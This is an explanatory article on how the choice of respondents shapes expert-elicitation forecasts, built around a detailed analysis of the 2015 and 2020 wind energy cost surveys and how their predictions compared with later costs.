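# Whether expert forecasts depend on who is asked

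## How expert surveys produce a forecast, and why the choice of respondents can matter

An expert elicitation is a structured survey or interview used to obtain numerical estimates, usually with ranges of uncertainty, from specialists. Governments and researchers use it when they need a number for something nobody can yet measure, such as the price of wind power in 2050 or the harm a little-studied pollutant does. Each expert gives a subjective probability distribution, which describes how likely they think the possible values are. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, regards such judgements as a valuable addition to other evidence for public policy. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk from the same year, Morgan warns against treating the method as a cheap replacement for scientific work.

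An expert survey builds its forecast from people's judgments, so the forecast can change depending on who is asked. In a 2015 survey of wind energy costs, a small group of leading experts expected larger cost reductions than the other respondents, while equipment manufacturers were more cautious about the near term. Knol, Slottje and colleagues (2010) write in *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* that the selection of experts can greatly affect both the result and its acceptance by other specialists.

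### From the invitation to the median answer

Knol and colleagues divide an expert survey into seven steps. The organisers establish what is uncertain, settle the scope and format, select the experts, write the questions, prepare the session, collect the judgements and, if they wish, combine them. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues followed this sequence in their 2015 wind survey, reported in *Forecasting Wind Energy Costs and Cost Drivers* (2016). They asked about the levelized cost of energy (LCOE), the price per unit of electricity that a plant must earn over its life to cover all its costs, including finance. They also specified which costs to count, because people in the industry disagree on whether the cost of building a wind farm includes its grid connection.

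No register of wind experts exists, so the organisers compiled a list from members of an International Energy Agency working group on wind costs and from industry associations, and let the people on it suggest others. They sent the survey to 482 experts, followed up with six waves of reminders and received 163 responses (34%). This way of recruiting favours people whom the organisers' contacts already know. Knol and colleagues describe a more formal method, used for an elicitation on ultrafine particles in the air. The organisers searched the literature for people who had written at least two peer-reviewed papers on the subject, asked them to nominate experts, and invited those with the most nominations, with no more than one from any organisation. Careful recruitment can still miss people. When researchers sought regulators for an elicitation on genetically modified crops, some were too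 busy and some were uncomfortable criticising another agency's risk assessment.

How many experts are enough depends on the purpose. Practitioners cited by Knol and colleagues recommend at least six and say the benefit of adding more starts to decline beyond twelve. That advice suits organisers who want a single figure, but a panel of twelve may include only two or three manufacturers and two or three academics, too few to compare the groups. This is partly why Wiser and colleagues surveyed a broad group. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends favouring people with substantive knowledge of the quantity in question over people trained in probability, but acknowledges that almost every choice of method in the field lacks empirical support.

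Each respondent then gives three numbers: the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The respondent sees a one-in-ten chance that the outcome will fall below the 10th percentile and a one-in-ten chance that it will exceed the 90th. The 50th percentile, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, serves as the best guess. Wiser and colleagues asked for the low and high values first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. They also told respondents to think of a typical wind project, so that the range would reflect uncertainty about the industry's future and not the difference between windy and calm sites.

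The organisers line up the best guesses from lowest to highest and report the one in the middle. They do the same separately for the low values and the high values. Wiser and colleagues call the outcome the "median-expert response". One extreme answer barely moves the median. Organisers can give some respondents more weight than others, but a plain median counts everyone equally, so it matters even more who is asked.

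### Doubt within one answer, disagreement between people

Such a survey produces two kinds of uncertainty, which readers easily confuse. Suppose a device costs 100 today and organisers ask five people what it will cost in ten years. The table shows the answers of two invented panels, one doubtful and one divided, as 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles.

| Respondent | Doubtful panel | Divided panel |
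|---|---|---|
| A | 50 / 70 / 95 | 35 / 40 / 45 |
| B | 55 / 72 / 100 | 50 / 55 / 60 |
| C | 50 / 75 / 105 | 70 / 75 / 80 |
| D | 60 / 78 / 100 | 90 / 95 / 100 |
| E | 60 / 80 / 110 | 105 / 110 / 115 |
| Median | 55 / 75 / 100 | 70 / 75 / 80 |

Both panels arrive at 75. In the doubtful panel the best guesses lie within 10 points of one another, yet every member allows for a range of at least 40 points. Members of the divided panel are each sure to within 10 points, and their best guesses run from 40 to 110. Since their ranges do not overlap, at least four of the five will miss. The bottom row conceals this completely: a median range of 70 to 80 looks like confidence, when in fact no two people agree. (Nor does the median respondent have to exist. Nobody in the doubtful panel gave the answer 55 / 75 / 100.)

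Agreement among forecasters is a poor guide to how sure each of them is. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) compared the two using surveys from 1969 to 1981, in which American economic forecasters gave both single figures and probability distributions for inflation and national output. The spread of the single figures was generally smaller than the average forecaster's own uncertainty, particularly over short horizons, so the closeness of the forecasts overstated the forecasters' confidence.

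The choice of respondents matters more when specialists disagree with one another. If two more members who answer exactly as E does join each panel, the doubtful panel's median rises from 75 to 78, while the divided panel's rises from 75 to 95. So when specialists broadly agree, it hardly matters which of them reply, even if each is very unsure. But organisers see only the disagreement among the people they reached. Seven engineers from one company, for example, might agree closely because they have all read the same internal forecast.

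### Groups, and why a difference is not yet a bias

To test whether the mix of respondents matters, researchers group the answers by a trait of the respondents, such as their standing in the field. Wiser et al. had a core group of colleagues and outside specialists choose 42 leading experts by discussion, while other researchers judge standing by counting citations. Researchers also group respondents by past accuracy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey on artificial intelligence, most of the "superforecasters" are generalists who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Other groupings are based on employer, discipline, the region respondents know, and how highly they rate their own knowledge.

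These groups overlap, since a respondent in the wind survey could claim several regions and several kinds of expertise. Traits can also be correlated. If most of the leading experts worked at research institutes, a gap between their forecasts and those of other experts might reflect a difference between institutes and companies. Separating the two effects would require a sample large enough to compare leading experts with others at the same type of employer.

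Even a reliable difference between two groups' forecasts does not show which group is wrong. Suppose manufacturers expect the cost of a technology to fall by 10% and project developers expect 35%. The developers' forecast is more optimistic because they expect more progress. If the cost then falls by 35%, the manufacturers were too cautious, and if it falls by 10%, the developers were too optimistic. If it falls by 60%, both groups were too cautious. Optimism bias is a systematic error towards optimistic forecasts, so only a comparison with outcomes can establish it. A single outcome is weak evidence, because one surprise, such as a collapse in interest rates, can make a whole group's forecasts look accurate by chance. The median forecast of the full sample cannot replace outcomes in this comparison, because it depends on who replied.

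### Five explanations for a gap, and chance

The simplest explanation for a disagreement between two groups of experts is that they have different information. A turbine designer sees new models years before they reach the market, and a banker sees the terms on which lenders will finance them. If that is why the groups disagree, the survey's organisers can use the gap to decide whom to ask for evidence.

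A selection effect arises when people with certain views are more likely to enter a field, be invited to a survey or reply to it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that people who already expect fast AI progress are more likely to make a career in AI, so the profession would tend to forecast early dates even if nothing its members learned at work supported those dates. AI Impacts acknowledges that greater expertise could equally explain why AI researchers might give earlier dates than outsiders. Survey organisers can check for selection in who replies by comparing response rates, but this does not detect selection in who enters the field or is invited.

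Desirability bias, or wishful expectation, is the tendency to sincerely believe an outcome is more likely because one wants it. In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) distinguish biases caused by preferring a result from those caused by faulty thinking, and hold that both experts and ordinary people are open to bias.

A strategic forecast differs from what the forecaster believes because stating it brings some advantage. Knol and colleagues caution that experts may want to influence the outcome of an elicitation, especially on topics where their values differ. A commercial stake can push a forecast in either direction. A manufacturer might promise steep cost reductions to win public support, or understate them so that customers do not wait for lower prices.

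Finally, two groups may give different answers because they interpret the same question differently. If developers include the grid connection in their costs and manufacturers leave it out, their estimates can differ even when they agree about the technology. Experts who took part in an elicitation on flame retardants, *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, named misunderstood questions as a possible influence on the results. A question's format alone can also have a large effect. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers put the 50% chance 17 years away. Others gave the chance after fixed numbers of years, and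 their answers put the 50% chance 34 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned the two versions at random, so the difference cannot come from who the respondents were.

Chance is a serious alternative to all five explanations because the groups are often so small that one missing response can shift the forecast. Suppose six experts give best guesses for a cost reduction of 10%, 15%, 20%, 40%, 45% and 50%. Their median is 30%, halfway between the third and fourth answers. If the most cautious expert doesn't respond, the median rises to 40%. If the most hopeful expert doesn't respond instead, it falls to 20%.

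A small panel can be just as lopsided when its members are chosen at random. Each expert drawn from a large profession has an even chance of giving a forecast above the profession's median. With six experts, the chance that at least five fall on the same side of that median is 14 in 64, or 22%. If forecasts across the profession follow a bell curve centred on 25%, with the middle half between 15% and 35%, the median of six experts will miss 25% by more than 7 percentage points in roughly three draws out of ten.

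Six leading experts answered the wind survey's questions on floating offshore turbines. Their median forecast was a 38% cost reduction by 2030, against 15% for the other 38 respondents. The median for all 44 was 25%, so leaving out six people lowered it by ten points, which makes even the larger group's median less stable than the group's size suggests.

Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false discovery. Wiser and colleagues sorted their respondents in five ways, into seventeen groups, for each of three kinds of wind power. If a researcher makes twenty independent comparisons between groups that do not really differ, and counts any gap large enough that chance would produce it only one time in twenty, the probability of at least one false discovery is 64%. A moderate gap that appears again among new respondents is therefore better evidence than a very large one found once,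 in a small group, after many comparisons.

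## The 2015 wind energy survey: leading experts and equipment manufacturers

Wiser and colleagues designed their 2015 survey to compare groups of respondents. Many elicitations consist of long interviews with fewer than 20 people. To learn whether a small panel would give a different forecast from a large sample, they included 42 "leading experts" among the 482 people they invited, and could separate these experts' answers from everyone else's.

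The organisers considered these 42 people uniquely qualified. Twenty-two of them replied (52%), compared with 141 of the other 440 (32%). According to the published list of respondents, four of the 22 worked for turbine makers (General Electric, Siemens, Suzlon and Vestas) and at least six for companies that develop, own or finance wind farms. Most of the rest came from consultancies, universities and public bodies. Manufacturers' staff made up about the same share of the leading experts (18%) as of the whole sample (15%), so a shortage of manufacturers cannot explain why the leading experts' forecasts differed from the others'.

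The survey covered three kinds of wind power. Onshore wind was already a mature industry. Fixed-bottom offshore turbines, which stand on foundations in the seabed, were in commercial use, mainly in Europe. Floating offshore turbines, which sit on moored platforms, existed only as demonstration projects. Respondents chose which kinds to answer questions about, and 134 answered on onshore wind, 110 on fixed-bottom and 44 on floating. They estimated the LCOE of a typical new project in 2020, 2030 and 2050, assuming that general interest rates and material prices would not change.

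### From five inputs to one price

For 2014 and 2030, respondents also estimated the five inputs that determine LCOE. Wiser and colleagues offered default values for 2014, which respondents could accept or replace.

| Input | Onshore | Fixed-bottom offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost (building the project) | $1,800 per kW | $4,600 per kW |
| Operating cost | $60 per kW a year | $110 per kW a year |
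| Capacity factor (average output as a share of the maximum) | 35% | 45% |
| Project life | 20 years | 20 years |
| Cost of finance (the average return that lenders and shareholders require) | 8% | 10% |
| **Resulting LCOE** | **$79 per MWh** | **$169 per MWh** |

The standard formula adds a year's share of the capital cost to a year's operating cost and divides the sum by a year's output:

LCOE = (capital cost × annuity factor × tax factor + operating cost) ÷ annual output

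The annuity factor converts a sum spent today into equal yearly payments. It is r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the cost of finance after inflation and n is the project life in years. The tax factor is (1 − t × d) ÷ (1 − t), where t is the income tax rate and d is the present value of the depreciation the owner can deduct per dollar spent on construction. Wiser and colleagues assumed a 25% tax rate, 2% inflation and depreciation in equal amounts over 20 years.

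At the default values, one kilowatt of onshore capacity runs at 35% of its maximum over the 8,760 hours of a year and produces 3.07 MWh. An 8% cost of finance is 5.9% in real terms with 2% inflation, and at that rate the capital cost of $1,800, spread over 20 years, comes to $155 a year. Tax raises this to $182, and operation adds $60, for a total of $242 a year. Dividing that by 3.07 MWh gives $79 per MWh. The same calculation for fixed-bottom offshore wind gives $168 per MWh, a dollar below the survey's figure.

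Most respondents kept the defaults: 103 of 134 onshore and 88 of 110 offshore. Those who changed the onshore figure mostly lowered it, often with cheap American sites in mind, and their median was $64. Those who changed the offshore figure mostly raised it, and their median was $189. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, a paper on the 2020 repeat of the survey, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the default may have caused anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, and suspect that many respondents accepted it to save time.

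The results below are percentage reductions from each respondent's own 2014 baseline. Floating wind had no baseline because no commercial projects existed, so its reductions are relative to the respondent's baseline for fixed-bottom wind.

### Leading experts expected larger reductions, especially by 2050

The table gives each group's median best guess, from the appendix to the report by Wiser and colleagues.

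| Wind power and group | Respondents | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore, leading experts | 17 | 13% | 27% | 48% |
| Onshore, all others | 117 | 10% | 24% | 35% |
| Fixed-bottom, leading experts | 15 | 15% | 35% | 51% |
| Fixed-bottom, all others | 95 | 10% | 29% | 40% |
| Floating, leading experts | 6 | 5% | 38% | 50% |
| Floating, all others | 38 | 7% increase | 15% | 31% |

The leading experts were more optimistic than the others in all nine comparisons, so the gap does not depend on one odd result. The comparisons are not independent, though, because the leading experts' answers all came from the same 22 people. For onshore wind, the gap was small for 2030 and large for 2050. From a starting price of $79, the leading experts' forecasts imply $58 in 2030 and $41 in 2050, while the others' forecasts imply $60 and $51.

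Including the leading experts made little difference to the full survey's forecast when many others had answered the same question. The median forecast for onshore wind was a 24% cost reduction by 2030 with or without them, and for fixed-bottom offshore wind it was 30% with them and 29% without. The choice between a small panel and a large sample mattered much more. If Wiser and colleagues had surveyed only their leading experts, as many elicitations would, they would have reported a 48% reduction for onshore wind by 2050 instead of 35%.

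The two groups disagreed more about the best case than the worst case. For onshore wind in 2030, the leading experts saw a one-in-ten chance that costs would fall by more than 57%, while the others saw the same chance of a fall of more than 44%. In their pessimistic (90th-percentile) estimates, the leading experts had costs unchanged from 2014 and the others had them rising by 2%. The pattern was the same for fixed-bottom and floating offshore wind. The leading experts therefore gave wider ranges as well as lower best guesses for cost.

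The leading experts' optimism came from their forecasts for some of the five inputs. For onshore wind, they expected capital costs to fall by 17% by 2030, compared with 11% for the others, and operating costs to fall by 17%, compared with 9%. Their medians for the other three inputs matched those of the others. For fixed-bottom offshore wind, they expected lower capital costs (down 18% against 14%), a higher capacity factor (up 11% against 4%) and a longer project life (up 25% against 15%), but were slightly less optimistic than the others about operating costs and finance.

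The leading experts also did not expect bigger turbines than the other respondents did. For fixed-bottom projects in Europe, the eight leading experts who answered expected a typical turbine of 10 MW in 2030, while the others expected 11 MW.

For floating wind, the leading experts expected the capacity factor to be 20% above the fixed-bottom baseline and the cost of finance to be 15% below it. The others expected a capacity factor 8% above the baseline and no change in the cost of finance. The leading experts' medians come from only six people. The only difference between the groups that appears in all three kinds of wind power is that the leading experts expected a larger fall in capital cost.

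### Manufacturers expected the offshore savings to come later

Wiser and colleagues also sorted respondents by employer. Their "wind deployment" group, called "developers and owners" here for short, combines developers, owners, financiers, operators and construction contractors. Another group consists of turbine and component manufacturers. The remaining groups are researchers, other private companies in the wind industry, and a combined group of government agencies and non-profit organisations.

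For fixed-bottom offshore wind in 2030, the median reduction expected by the 12 manufacturers was 9%, compared with 36% for the 16 developers and owners. The medians of the other three groups were 26%, 29% and 32%, so the manufacturers were 17 percentage points below the next-lowest group, while the developers and owners were only 4 points above the next-highest.

From the $169 baseline, a 9% reduction would lower the price to about $154 per MWh, and a 36% reduction to about $108. For a 500 MW wind farm with a capacity factor of 45%, the difference is about $90 million a year. A government that used the manufacturers' figure to plan its subsidies would budget for a much more expensive technology than one that used the developers' figure.

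The gap almost disappeared in the forecasts for 2050. Manufacturers expected a 41% reduction, the same as the median for the whole sample, implying a price of about $100. Developers and owners expected 45%, implying about $93. Developers expected four-fifths of their total reduction to arrive by 2030, whereas manufacturers expected less than a quarter of theirs by then. Manufacturers saw only a one-in-ten chance that the 2030 reduction would exceed 32%, which was still smaller than the developers' best guess.

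The next table compares how much the two groups expected each input to change by 2030. The last column shows how far the default offshore price would fall, under the formula above, if only that input changed as the developers expected.

| Input, fixed-bottom offshore | Manufacturers | Developers and owners | Price reduction from the developers' change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | −4% | −18% | 15% |
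| Operating cost | −2% | −8% | 1% |
| Capacity factor | no change | +9% | 8% |
| Project life | no change | +23% | 6% |
| Cost of finance | no change | −20% | 13% |

Capital cost and finance account for most of the gap. A 20% fall in the cost of finance, from 10% to 8%, saves nearly as much as building the project 18% more cheaply, because an offshore wind farm spends most of its money before it sells any electricity. The manufacturers' median forecast included no such saving. The group was divided, though, since four of the nine manufacturers who rated possible sources of savings expected cheaper finance and smaller reserves for project risks to have a large effect.

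Both groups expected the typical turbine in European fixed-bottom projects to be 11 MW in 2030. They disagreed about what projects with such turbines would cost to build and finance, how much electricity they would produce and how long they would last.

Each of these input figures is a separate median, so they may not be consistent with one another. Putting all five of the developers' changes into the formula lowers the price by 38%, close to the 36% they forecast. The manufacturers' changes together lower it by only 4%, less than half of the 9% they forecast. Some manufacturers might expect cheaper construction and others higher output. They would all then forecast a lower price, but the median for each input would barely change.

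### Little sign of the gap onshore, and no manufacturers on floating wind

In their summary, Wiser and colleagues describe equipment manufacturers as more cautious about the nearer term, without limiting this to offshore wind. For onshore wind, however, 22 manufacturers expected a 23% cost reduction by 2030, and 22 developers and owners expected 22%. Manufacturers also expected slightly larger reductions than developers by 2020 (12% against 10%) and by 2050 (36% against 34%). *The World's Leading Experts Opine on Future Wind Energy Costs*, a conference poster on the survey by Berkhout, Lacal-Arantegui and colleagues (2016), describes the result more accurately, with manufacturers "sometimes" expecting smaller reductions, especially in the near term for fixed-bottom offshore wind.

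The groups gave similar onshore totals but disagreed on some of the details. Manufacturers expected capital costs to fall by only 3%, against 12% for all respondents. They also differed from leading experts on how the industry might reach the low end of its cost range. Among manufacturers, 48% ranked research and development as the most important route and 10% chose the gradual learning that comes with a growing market, compared with 25% and 47% of leading experts.

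No manufacturer answered the cost questions on floating wind, so the survey's 25% forecast for floating turbines excludes the views of the group that was by far the most cautious about fixed-bottom ones. The survey doesn't show whether manufacturers would have been equally cautious about floating turbines, but its two offshore forecasts come from different groups of respondents.

### Offshore specialists, market analysts and component specialists

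Respondents who answered only on offshore wind were more optimistic about it than those who also answered on onshore wind. The 28 offshore specialists expected the cost of energy from fixed-bottom turbines to fall 36% by 2030, while the other 82 respondents expected it to fall 28%. For floating turbines, the medians were 25% and 20%. The specialists expected a smaller fall in the capital cost of fixed-bottom projects (11% against 16%). Their larger overall reduction came mostly from the cost of finance, which they expected to fall 17%, compared with only 1% among the others.

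The split between offshore specialists and people who work on both kinds of wind power overlaps with the one between developers and manufacturers. Of the 32 developers and owners in the survey, 22 answered on onshore wind and ten did not, so about ten of the 16 who gave fixed-bottom forecasts were offshore specialists. By the same reasoning, at most three of the 12 manufacturers were. Some of the apparent difference between developers and manufacturers may therefore be a difference between specialists and non-specialists. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because specialists differed from the others by 8 percentage points, while developers differed from manufacturers by 27.

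Type of expertise mattered less, except for floating wind. People who claimed expertise in wind markets or cost analysis expected a 27% reduction onshore by 2030, while specialists in particular components or subsystems expected 24%. For fixed-bottom wind the figures were 31% and 29%. For floating wind they were 31% and 17%, largely because the market and cost analysts expected capital costs to be 12% below the fixed-bottom baseline, while the component specialists expected 4%. These groups overlap heavily, though. The 44 people who answered on floating wind made 76 claims of expertise between them.

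### How strong the evidence for the manufacturer gap is

Wiser and colleagues call their group comparisons "cursory" and say they planned a more thorough analysis. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) note in the journal article on the survey, *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, that most groups' results differ only slightly. Five years later, Wiser and colleagues described differences by organisation and expertise in both the 2015 and 2020 surveys as "modest, and generally not statistically significant". A difference of 27 percentage points is hardly modest, and "generally" leaves room for exceptions, but their overall verdict gives no reason to treat the manufacturer gap as established.

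The 12 manufacturers' median of 9% could be due to chance if forecasts that low were common enough in the whole sample. Suppose a quarter of all respondents expected a fixed-bottom reduction of 9% or less. A median that low requires at least six such answers among the 12, and a random draw of 12 respondents would include that many about 5% of the time. Wiser and colleagues compared dozens of groups, so a result with a 5% probability would not be surprising. If only a tenth of respondents had expected so little, fewer than one draw in a thousand would include at least six such answers, and chance would be a poor explanation.

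That calculation treats the 12 manufacturers as independent, which they may not have been. Seven of the survey's respondents worked for Siemens and four for Vestas. If colleagues gave similar answers, the median could reflect the outlook of one or two large firms rather than that of manufacturers in general.

The default baseline could also have widened the gap. A manufacturer might believe that a typical offshore project cost $189 per MWh in 2014, the median among respondents who replaced the default, and expect $154 in 2030, a reduction of 19%. If that manufacturer accepted the $169 default to save time and entered the same 2030 figure, the survey would record a reduction of 9%. The published results don't show that manufacturers did this more often than developers, but in a group of 12, a few such answers would be enough to move the median.

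The pattern of answers only weakly supports another possible explanation, that manufacturers were cautious because they had a commercial stake. Turbine makers also sell to onshore developers, yet they forecast slightly larger reductions for onshore wind than those developers did. Two of the inputs behind the offshore gap, finance and project life, also depend more on lenders and on how owners run their wind farms than on turbine prices, so developers may have known more about both.

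Because most groups gave similar answers, Wiser and colleagues conclude that any bias in the survey was either limited or shared by nearly all of them. Comparing the groups cannot show which is true, because a bias they all share would not make their answers differ.

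## How the wind forecasts turned out, and what the 2020 repeat found

Wind power became cheaper much faster than the 2015 respondents expected. In their paper on the 2020 repeat, Wiser and colleagues compare the 2015 forecasts with published estimates of the actual costs of new projects. Between 2014 and 2019, average LCOE fell by 28–36% onshore and by 28–49% offshore, depending on the estimate.

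The leading experts' median forecasts for 2020 were reductions of 13% for onshore wind and 15% for fixed-bottom offshore wind. From the survey's default starting prices, those reductions give $69 and $144 per MWh. The others forecast 10% for both, which gives $71 and $152. The actual reductions by 2019 give $51–57 onshore and $86–122 offshore. By then, onshore wind had already passed the 27% reduction that the leading experts expected by 2030.

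Costs fell below even the median respondent's low (10th-percentile) estimate, both onshore and offshore. Under those estimates, each miss had a one-in-ten chance. Because the same interest rates and steel prices affect both kinds of wind power, the chance of missing both was closer to one in ten than to the one in a hundred expected if the outcomes were independent. Wiser and colleagues cautiously conclude that experts may understate uncertainty.

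They find the causes hard to separate. Finance and materials became cheaper, partly because of changes in the wider economy that respondents had been told to ignore, but for onshore wind this explains a gap of perhaps 5% of LCOE. Governments increasingly awarded contracts by auction instead of paying fixed prices, which forced developers to compete on cost. Turbines also grew faster than expected. The 2015 respondents thought the typical European offshore turbine would grow from 3.4 MW in 2014 to 11 MW in 2030. By 2019 it had reached 7 MW, so 47% of the expected growth had happened in 31% of the time.

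Other forecasting methods did no better. A learning curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the world's installed capacity doubles. Onshore wind costs had fallen by 10–20% per doubling over the long term, but they fell by 35–46% per doubling between 2014 and 2019. By some estimates, offshore costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so a learning curve would probably have predicted a further rise. *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), a commentary from Berkeley Lab, which led both surveys, says that the 2015 experts "got it wrong" and that virtually all other forecasts from that time did too.

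### Which respondents came closest

Wiser and colleagues scored the 2015 respondents' accuracy in two ways and tested whether the scores were related to the respondents' traits. For offshore wind, the more accurate forecasters tended to be leading experts. For onshore wind, they tended to have broad expertise in wind markets or whole wind plants, rather than single components, and to know several regions. The type of organisation a respondent worked for was not statistically related to accuracy.

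The forecasts compared here all missed by a wide margin. Even if the actual offshore reduction was 28%, the smallest estimate, the leading experts' median forecast for 2020 was 13 percentage points too low and the others' was 18.

The result for organisations is also weaker than it sounds. Only 12 manufacturers gave fixed-bottom forecasts, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between them and the developers. The result does count against the idea that manufacturers were uniformly and strongly cautious about the next few years, because such a group would have scored noticeably worse.

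The more accurate respondents had two other things in common. Their low estimates and best guesses were more optimistic than other people's, and the distance between the two was larger. A widely used measure called the quantile score, which is not necessarily one of the two that Wiser and colleagues used, shows why an unexpectedly large fall in costs rewards such answers. When the outcome is below all three of a respondent's estimates, the penalty is:

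0.9 × (low estimate − outcome) + 0.5 × (best guess − outcome) + 0.1 × (high estimate − outcome)

Suppose the cost turns out to be $55. A respondent who answered $65, $70 and $80 gets a penalty of 19. Another who answered $58, $67 and $82 gets a penalty of 11.4, mostly because of the lower low estimate. Taking a dollar off the low estimate improves the score nine times as much as taking a dollar off the high one. The improvement is the same whether the respondent had good reasons for the low estimate or just tends to imagine very good outcomes.

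### Skill or a lucky lean

When costs fall below nearly every forecast, ranking forecasters by accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by optimism. The leading experts had the more optimistic median in all nine comparisons in 2015, so they were bound to do well if costs fell sharply. They may have understood the industry better, or they may usually expect more progress than others do and have made these forecasts when progress happened to be fast.

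The history of offshore wind shows how much the ranking of forecasters depends on the period. If someone had run the same survey in 2000 and scored it in 2014, after costs had risen, the most pessimistic respondents would probably have been the most accurate. A group that always leans towards optimism would have ranked behind them in 2014 and ahead of them over the period that ended in 2019, with no change in its skill.

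One result is weak evidence of whether the leading experts are skilled or merely lean towards optimism. Suppose an observer thinks the two explanations equally likely. Suppose also that a skilled group would beat the other respondents in eight tests out of ten, while a group that merely leans towards optimism would win five out of ten, because costs are as likely to turn out lower than expected as higher. One win would then raise the probability of skill from 50% to 62%. Five wins in a row, on technologies whose costs move independently, would raise it to 91%.

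The leading experts' wider ranges do not settle the matter either. Recognising that the future is very uncertain is a forecasting skill, but their onshore range for 2030 was wider almost entirely at the optimistic end. If they were better forecasters in general, one might expect their advantage to extend to onshore wind, but it did not clearly do so. However, their onshore forecasts for 2020 were closer to everyone else's, so the test had less of a difference to detect.

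### The 2020 repeat

A second survey, run from July to September 2020, could show whether the differences between groups would appear again, though not who had been right about 2030 or 2050. Wiser and colleagues started from their 2015 list, removed people who had retired or left the industry, and added many new names. They invited 645 experts and received 140 replies (22%). Of the 184 people they now classed as leading experts, 55 replied (30%).

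The main forecast dates were 2030 in the first survey and 2035 in the second, each 16 years after the baseline year. The table compares the median reductions, with the number of respondents in brackets. The newer figures come from *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021).

| Wind power and group | 2015 survey, by 2030 | 2020 survey, by 2035 |
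|---|---|---|
| Onshore, leading experts | 27% (17) | 29% (32) |
| Onshore, all others | 24% (117) | 24% (65) |
| Onshore, manufacturers | 23% (22) | 23% (16) |
| Onshore, developers and owners | 22% (22) | 26% (20) |
| Fixed-bottom, leading experts | 35% (15) | 35% (33) |
| Fixed-bottom, all others | 29% (95) | 34% (38) |
| Fixed-bottom, manufacturers | 9% (12) | 43% (9) |
| Fixed-bottom, developers and owners | 36% (16) | 28% (15) |
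| Floating, leading experts | 38% (6) | 23% (19) |
| Floating, all others | 15% (38) | 17% (18) |

Manufacturers were no longer more cautious than developers about offshore wind in 2020. Their median expected cost reduction for fixed-bottom turbines was 27 percentage points smaller than the developers' in 2015, but 15 points larger in 2020. Eight manufacturers also answered on floating wind this time. They expected costs 23% below the fixed-bottom baseline by 2035, while the ten developers expected costs 6% above it.

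This reversal makes it hard to believe that manufacturers are consistently cautious, whether by temperament or because of a commercial stake. They were still selling turbines to developers in 2020, so any incentive to understate future savings should have remained. Chance is a good explanation for the reversal, since the groups had only 12 and nine people. New information might also have changed the manufacturers' minds, but it was probably not about turbine size, since both groups expected offshore turbines of about 20 MW in 2035. They disagreed more about output and durability. Manufacturers expected the capacity factor to rise by 10% and project life by 22%, while developers expected increases of 2% and 13%.

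One detail of the 2015 gap did recur in 2020, when developers expected a larger fall in the cost of finance for fixed-bottom projects than manufacturers did (16% against 8%). Onshore, manufacturers expected the larger fall, so this is only weak evidence that developers know something about finance that manufacturers do not.

### Why the leading experts stood out less

The leading experts were again more optimistic than the others for all three kinds of wind power. Wiser and colleagues describe the difference as slight and not statistically significant. But they compared the leading experts with the full sample, which included the leading experts themselves. Leading experts made up 39% of that sample, up from 13% in 2015, so any difference looks smaller than it would in a comparison with the other respondents.

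At the 16-year horizon, the onshore gap grew from 3 percentage points in 2015 to 5 in 2020. The fixed-bottom gap fell from 6 points to 1 because the other respondents became more optimistic while the leading experts' median stayed the same. The other respondents may have learned from the rapid fall in offshore costs, which the leading experts had come closer to predicting. For floating wind, the change came mostly from the leading experts, whose median dropped from 38% to 23%. The 38% figure came from only six people and was probably a fluke.

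The larger leading group could also have diluted a real difference. The organisers put 9% of invitees in this group in 2015 and 29% in 2020. If the 42 most eminent people expected reductions 6 points larger than everyone else did, and the other 142 "leading" experts were no different from ordinary respondents, the whole group's average expected reduction would be only 1.4 points larger than that of ordinary respondents. However, Wiser and colleagues say they chose the new group carefully and have more confidence in its selection and diversity than before.

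The 2020 survey also required each respondent to estimate 2019 costs, with no default to accept. The 2015 default could have widened the gap between the leading experts and the other respondents if the leading experts were more likely to keep it despite knowing that new projects were already cheaper. Their forecasts would then have included savings that had already happened. Nobody has tested this, and asking for personal estimates cannot explain why the onshore gap did not shrink.

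In both 2015 and 2020, leading experts were more optimistic than the other respondents about capital costs for all three kinds of wind power. In 2020, their median forecast was a 17% fall for onshore projects, compared with 14% among the others, and a 25% fall for fixed-bottom projects, compared with 21%. For floating projects, they expected no change from the fixed-bottom baseline, while the others expected a 9% increase. Some of the same people probably answered both surveys, so the two results are not fully independent, but they still suggest a small, steady difference in outlook.

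### Wind costs since 2020

After costs fell unexpectedly in 2014–2019, the 2020 respondents forecast percentage reductions similar to those forecast in 2015, but from a much lower base. Their median forecasts for 2050 were 37% below the 2019 baseline for onshore wind and 49% below it for fixed-bottom offshore wind. In dollars, the forecast costs were 43% and 54% lower than the 2015 forecasts for the same year. For onshore wind, the expected pace is a cost reduction of about 13% per doubling of capacity, which is back within the long-term range.

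Costs then stopped falling so steeply. According to *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (IRENA, 2025), an annual report by the International Renewable Energy Agency, the global average LCOE in 2024 rose by 3% for onshore wind and 4% for offshore wind. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports that both fell in 2025, to $33 per MWh for onshore wind and $78 for offshore. Cheaper equipment pulled costs down that year, while more expensive finance and slightly lower output pushed them up.

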